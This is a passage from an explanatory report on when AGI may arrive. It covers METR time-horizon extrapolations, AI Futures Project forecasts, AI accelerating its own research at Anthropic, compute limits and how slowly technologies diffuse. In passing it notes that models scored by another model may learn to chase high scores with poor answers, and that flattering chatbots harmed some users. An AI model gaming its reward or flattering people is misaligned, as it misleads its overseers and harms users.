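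time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A full-time month of work is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. At 131 days each, the doublings take about 14.5 months, which gives a date of July 2027. At seven months each, they take almost 24 months, which gives April 2028. Repeating the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval gives a much wider range of dates.

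| Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Date if doubling takes 131 days | Date if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | December 2026 | April 2027 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly six doublings short of a month. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate to the 50% one. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach a month in May 2028, ten months later than the 50% horizon.

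LEAP's panellists evidently expected the trend to slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. When the survey opened, the best model achieved 80% success on tasks that take an expert up to 1.5 hours. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

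Mythos Preview's result came out before the survey closed. It was already close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

The method's most immediate weakness is that METR is running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its collection take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements beyond that length are unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the collection as nearly saturated. METR therefore could not use these tasks to confirm that a model had reached a month-long horizon.

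The calculation also assumes that software tasks are a good guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of more than two years at the recent pace and nearly four at the older one.

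Even in software, a month-long task differs from a month in a job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Epoch AI found much the same when it gave models its own staff's tasks. A 167-hour horizon would therefore be strong evidence that AI can carry out large, well-defined software projects, but most definitions of AGI require more.

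The doubling time could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it takes a large share, they can expand it only as fast as their total computing power grows, so the post forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its median forecast for AGI was still only three years away.

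A related forecast turned out to be too slow. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

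### A model of AI that speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project tries to account for AI increasingly helping to build better AI, which a simple trend line leaves out. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within the year. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of its writers. Lifland said that a specific story is more useful to think through but less likely to come true exactly as written.

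The group's later forecasts come from its AI Futures Model, whose first milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An Automated Coder would not be AGI under most definitions, since it might be poor at everything except programming. It matters in the model because faster programming speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI. The model then estimates when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and when superintelligence will follow.

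The main input is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with software improvements that get more out of the same hardware. The forecasting model projects how fast effective compute will grow and includes an estimate of how much an Automated Coder would require. At first the group based that estimate on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether time horizons will double faster as AI improves, and the date depends heavily on that assumption.

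In mid-2026 the group added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the growth in the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the calculation tracks the amount above 1.

In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

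The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of uplift, and the evidence for that estimate is poor. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 would bring the Automated Coder forward to the second half of 2027, while 1.04 would delay it until early 2030.

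Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement only modestly supports that date because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his co-authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

They also adjust the model's output by judgment. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen obstacles. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so AGI would arrive later if a government or company deliberately slowed development down.

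Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responds to news reports that misunderstood the first change. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026). They moved their forecasts slightly earlier again that summer, when they judged that progress was going at about 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

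Other forecasters changed their minds in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared the published dates of well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates later during 2025, but that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These forecasters read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

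Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier again in November 2026 after a new METR report, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's latest estimate.

### Which dates can be compared?

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone in the same month, so the two-year gap between their medians reflects a real disagreement, as does the three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters. Most of the other differences are harder to interpret because the forecasts cover different events, were made at different times, or both. Company leaders' dates, which mostly fall between 2026 and 2029, have the same problem.

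In the table, "middle half" means the period between the dates to which forecasters give a 25% and a 75% chance.

| Source | Event | When forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Autumn 2023 | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
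| Participants in the AI Futures Project exercise | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2025 | 2030 | Not given |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations, assuming this happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Middle half: 2039–2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same as for LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Not given |
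| Metaculus | One system meets the four conditions, including the robot test | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | Middle half: March 2028–October 2036 |
| Extrapolation from METR data | AI has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person a month | May 2026 | No median; July 2027 or April 2028, depending on doubling time | December 2026–November 2028, from the confidence interval and both doubling times |
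| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Not given |
| Lifland (AI Productivity) | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Not given |

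## Why do informed people disagree about the date?

Forecasters disagree about what current systems lack, how much AI will speed up its own development, how well test results predict performance in real work, and how long the supply of chips, electricity and money can keep growing. Even forecasters who use the same model and predict the same milestone, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, can differ by two years.

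### Do present methods lack something essential?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling usually means training larger models on more data with more computing power.

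Whether they were right depends on what counts as a current approach. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Developers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of his company's models in December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports how he compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, because o1 had far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

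If scaling meant bigger pretraining runs, the doubters were largely right about their own time. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. But reinforcement learning was already in use when the survey came out, and scaling it up has taken models much further than most of the doubters probably expected.

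Pretraining has since begun to pay off again. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives its models' losses on OpenAI's own code, under the name log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, which are standard, that means it typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37%. GPT-4, at 0.91, gave it 40%. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, at 0.76, gave it 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement.

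People who think present methods are enough can also point to earlier "missing ingredients" that emerged without anyone adding them. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls the old assumption that programmers would have to build the link between words and their meanings into a machine. Language models instead start without anything like a dictionary and develop a subtle representation of meaning during training.

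Continual learning may not follow that pattern. Pretraining rewards a model for grasping what words mean, because that helps it predict text. It doesn't obviously reward remembering a particular customer, and the developer freezes the model before any customers use it. It is less clear that models fall short at learning from few examples, since Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, though it had already read more than any person could. The sceptics therefore have a better case on lasting memory than they had on meaning, although written notes may be an adequate substitute in many jobs.

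A sceptic should change their mind if a model starts a job badly, improves over several months as a new employee does, and keeps the improvement without retraining. If models instead reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 and still don't improve at Epoch AI's board game after eight practice rounds, the case that they lack some necessary ingredient becomes much stronger.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

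A laboratory that hands coding and experiments to its AI should finish its next model sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes this loop. Its extreme form, in which AI designs its successors unaided, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

The speed of the loop depends on whether research gets harder as it advances. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation makes research twice as fast. The next generation takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. But suppose each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have already been found. Then every generation takes 12 months, so automation only keeps progress steady.

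AI has begun to help develop better AI. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude took part in more than 90% of that work. These figures describe who does the work, but it could still depend on a few human decisions about what to try.

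METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, looking for AI's effect on progress itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

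AI research and development has sped up more than even close observers expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

This argument rests heavily on evidence that few people can inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent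 pace look more impressive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. OpenAI's models also improved sharply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

There is also a simple reason why very productive researchers need not produce very fast progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but suppose it were true. If AI speeds up a share f of the development process by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone, then:

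overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI makes half of the process 12 times as fast (f = 1/2, s = 12), the whole process goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace, because the other half would take as long as before. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of the process by the same factor, the whole process would go about 5.7 times as fast. The overall speed-up therefore depends more on how much of the process AI can speed up than on how much faster it makes that part.

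Much of that remainder may be waiting for experiments. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could soon have more ideas than it can test.

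AI might overcome this by choosing better experiments. Pachocki points out that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everybody missed for years, and thinks a flood of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he notes METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

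Anthropic's figures could help settle this disagreement. If Claude's share of the research rose from a quarter to well over half and models still improved at about twice the old rate, the slower remaining work would be holding back progress. If models improved at four or five times the old rate without faster growth in compute, even people who now expect AGI in the 2040s should expect it sooner.

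### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons both depend on tasks with clear right answers. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) contrasts these tasks with ordinary jobs, where it may be unclear what needs doing, one task depends on another, the goal changes halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

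The way developers train models gives a reason to expect a lasting gap. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's output. A program can run code or check a proof millions of times at little cost, but judging a business plan takes an expert's time, and it may be years before anyone knows whether the plan worked. Developers can use another model as the judge, but the first model may then learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly, even if they are poor. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that faulty rewards can encourage models to chase scores.

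High scores have misled people before. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The essay disagrees with people who took METR's first time-horizon study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

But AI has overcome some supposed barriers. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by December 2027, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. This is good evidence that practice on exercises can lead to discovery, but weaker evidence about open-ended work, because new proofs can still be checked.

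The Remote Labor Index is more relevant, since people judge the results. Its best scores have risen quickly, so AI is making some progress on messier tasks, however much of that comes from what it learns on checkable ones. If open-ended work lags behind checkable tasks by only a year or two, a forecast of AGI around 2030 hardly changes, but a gap that keeps widening could add decades.

Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's tasks would give useful evidence about the date, as long as Epoch kept the present tasks instead of removing those that models master. If models met the employee standard on most of them by the end of 2027, without special training for them, that would support the earlier dates. Another year in which models produced famous proofs but passed none of these tasks would support the later ones.

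### Chips, electricity and money

The world's supply of AI computing grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and May 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is nearly fivefold a year. Some of the reasons for this growth will not recur. Chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could redirect them to AI. They could also switch factories from making other chips to making AI chips. Developers had vast amounts of digital text that they had not yet used.

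Electricity supply cannot grow nearly as fast as computing for AI. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, which means growth of about 16% a year. It expects delays in connecting to power grids and shortages of memory, chip packaging and electrical equipment. More efficient chips will help, as will giving AI a larger share of data centres' power, but they probably can't sustain a fivefold annual increase in computing for the rest of the decade.

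Investors have become more nervous too. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, and Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. The main American index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make future data centres harder to pay for, particularly for companies such as OpenAI that depend on outside money, though most of those already under construction will still open.

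Kaplan's figures are the best reply to these arguments. If Anthropic can lead the field with training runs below 10²⁶ calculations, AGI may not require the enormous runs that forecasters once assumed. Customers are also covering more of the cost. Todd reports that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by their sales at the time. But physical limits could delay AGI even if they don't stop any training runs, because a shortage of chips would slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

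The companies' spending plans for 2027 and 2028 should provide a fairly clean test of whether computing power is the limit on progress. If the companies cut spending sharply and gains in ability slowed a year or so later, that would support the forecasters who expect this limit. If models kept improving at the same rate after such a cut, those forecasters would have to give the limit much less weight.

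### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, an educational website. Most who described their experience had worked or studied in AI for five years or less, and half the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts predicted benchmark scores well but revenue poorly.

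| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
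| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Many forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath over the following year. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. He had not known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings.

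AI researchers have made larger mistakes. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Todd reports that in Grace's 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

The boldest forecast is not necessarily the best. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five and counted only one as correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The failures included Musk's and Altman's predictions for 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five prominent predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, but three of the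 four failures were about AI doing people's jobs. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, while those who predicted it would transform the world so far have not.

Even good benchmark forecasts would not settle the date of AGI, because people disagree about what the benchmarks imply. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can predict the same scores and still disagree about AGI, as Lifland does with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between the two is how strongly they take benchmark progress as evidence of progress towards AGI.

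An influential forecast from 2020 had the same difficulty. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute AGI would need and how quickly effective compute would grow, then calculated when there would be enough. She based the requirement on five guesses, some of them comparisons with the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that computing power would drive the boom, but finds her central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. Even a perfect measurement of growth would not settle the date, because people can still disagree about the requirement. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, two people whose estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 1,000 will predict dates three years apart. If it grows threefold a year, their dates will be more than six years apart.

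AI revenue has exceeded the forecasts of both people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late. That is hard to explain if AI's abilities exist mainly on benchmarks, since customers pay for usefulness and not for test scores. But a company earns the same subscription whether its AI replaces an expert or makes one faster, so revenue doesn't show which is happening. Lifland and Erdil would probably both learn more from how much finished work customers accept without having a person check it.

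## How quickly would AGI reach ordinary life?

Knowing when AGI would arrive would not be enough to predict when it would change everyday life. A laboratory could have a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks years before a local council or letting agent uses one. Economists call the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use diffusion, and it has often taken decades.

### Four steps

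Diffusion has four steps: someone develops a capability, a company sells a product based on it, organisations adopt the product, and daily life changes. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the first three with an example from law. An AI company creates a new language model, a developer builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms adopt the tool. The fourth step might come when a tenant who could never afford a lawyer gets back a deposit the landlord wrongly kept.

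Unreliability is the main obstacle to turning a capability into a product. If a model gets each stage of a job right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a 20-stage job without an error only about 67% of the time. That is good enough for a demonstration, but not for a product people pay for. METR's time horizons are likewise much shorter when the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%.

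Organisations then have to consider liability, regulation and retraining before they buy the product. A law firm is responsible for what it submits to a court, so somebody has to check that the tool hasn't invented a case. Regulators may forbid some uses, and staff need time to learn. *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz about a Gallup survey of 21,648 American employees, reports that 21% of frequent AI users spent more time checking and correcting its output. Another 21% spent extra time learning the tools.

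The last step depends on things the adopting organisation doesn't control. Helping lawyers work faster doesn't increase the number of judges, so the tenant may still wait months for a hearing. Physical work also needs equipment. An AI system may diagnose a faulty boiler from a photograph, but a person or a robot still has to fit the new part.

### Why electric factories took forty years

American factories went through all four steps when they switched from steam to electricity. A factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). At that time, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered the whole building. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop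 the entire factory.

The first factories to go electric replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The biggest change came when they gave every machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts and rearrange the building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the resulting single-storey factories, where materials moved quickly from one machine to the next and managers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

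The dates below come from these two studies and from the economic historian Paul David (1990). *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* includes his estimate for motors around 1900.

| Date | Stage of electrification in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probable first use of electricity to drive factory machines |
| 1899 | 3% of homes have electric lighting |
| About 1900 | Electric motors supply less than 5% of factories' mechanical power |
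| 1919 | Electricity supplies just over 50% of factory power |
| 1929 | Electricity supplies nearly 80% of factory power |

Productivity barely responded until the end of this period. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked, because it didn't pay to tear them down. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose sharply, and the investment climate of the 1920s favoured new buildings. Better motors alone would not have produced the surge. Steam had also been slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in IMF (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because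 the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

The comparison with electricity helps explain how a technology can be plainly better and still change little for years, when its buyers fit it into an organisation designed for something else. Electricity's forty years are not a forecast for AI, though, because much of that time went on building power stations and running cables, while AI can use existing computers and networks.

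### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with its transformative effects taking decades. Separate limits apply to how fast new methods are developed, how fast they become useful products and how fast those products are widely adopted. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and whose effects depend on how institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. They present their forecast as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it.

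Their argument doesn't depend on AI staying at its 2025 level. They describe a future with far more advanced systems, in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. But they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan adds that a big gap separates models from products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

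Some effects on daily life don't depend on institutions. A lonely person with a phone can start using an AI companion the evening it is released, without waiting for an employer or a regulator. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened when the guide appeared.

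The two writers later revised their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. None of the four theses that sum up their view gives a timescale.

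They also criticise people who point to an obstacle and stop there. Clinical trials, for example, would delay new medicines even if AI designed them overnight, but the next question is whether testing could become faster. Other delays are partly a choice. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If they are right, the estimate of "decades" depends on people's choices as well as the technology. A government that reformed its rules could shorten the wait, and its citizens would notice AGI sooner than people in neighbouring countries.

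### The case for a faster spread

Manufacturers had to redesign their factories because an electric motor replaced only the source of power, whereas AGI could do all the work of someone who works at a computer. Companies already know how to bring in such a worker by setting up an account, assigning a manager and explaining the job. They could do the same with a system that can use the same email and accounting software as everyone else. If the system could also retain what it learned from experience, which current models do poorly, a company could train one copy and put a hundred more to work the next day.

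A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would do if machines took over that too. This is a better argument about the size of the change than about its speed, because a large change can still take a long time.

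AI could also help companies adopt it by connecting itself to their old databases, writing the manuals and training the staff. This has begun on a small scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

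AI could speed up only part of its own adoption. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to adopt an AI system, with four months for software and training and eight for legal review, talks with staff and approval from its regulator. If AI did the software and training work instantly, the bank would still need the other eight months. AI could prepare the documents for those steps, but people would have to agree to them and accept responsibility if something went wrong.

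New companies could avoid some of these delays because they have no old procedures to replace. A start-up designed around AI might undercut established firms before they finish reorganising, although a new bank would still need a licence and customers who trust it.

An AI system that takes over an existing job also resembles the motor at Taftville. An insurer might cut its costs within a year or two while its customers still filled in the same forms and waited for the same letters. They would see a real difference only when somebody redesigned the service, perhaps to settle claims during the first phone call. The case for rapid change is therefore stronger for the third step than for the fourth. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* takes a middle position. It says that sustained double-digit economic growth is possible in an age of AI, but that earlier transitions took a long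 time, even though each was faster than the last.

### What current use shows

More than a billion people, at least one in eight worldwide, use AI. Businesses have moved more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. The current share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

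Gallup's surveys of American employees give the clearest trend in AI use at work. The latest figures come from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). The earlier ones come from *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*.

| Use of AI at work | Mid-2023 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
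|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 21% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 11% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 4% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI every day rose by six percentage points between August 2025 and August 2026, a 60% increase. Half of employees would use AI every day by spring 2032 if the share kept rising by six points a year, or by around the start of 2029 if it kept growing by 60% a year. Either date could be wrong, since some jobs offer little reason to use a chatbot.

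The Census and Gallup figures differ so much because Census counts firms and Gallup counts employees. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, gives 18% of firms for late 2025 and early 2026, but 32% when larger employers count for more. Employees also use AI on their own initiative. In February 2026, half of employees used it at work, but only 41% said their organisation had adopted it, so at least 9% were using it without knowing of any decision by their organisation to adopt it.

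AI has changed people's habits more than company profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year before. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) describes a separate study of almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries, in which 69% of firms used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

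AI capability was improving quickly around the time of McKinsey's survey. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026, but the share of organisations with any effect on profit did not change. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, though one year is a short test. They would also predict the finding that the 6% of respondents who reported the largest benefits were more likely to have redesigned how work gets done. Diario TI points out that the survey can't show that the redesign caused the benefits.

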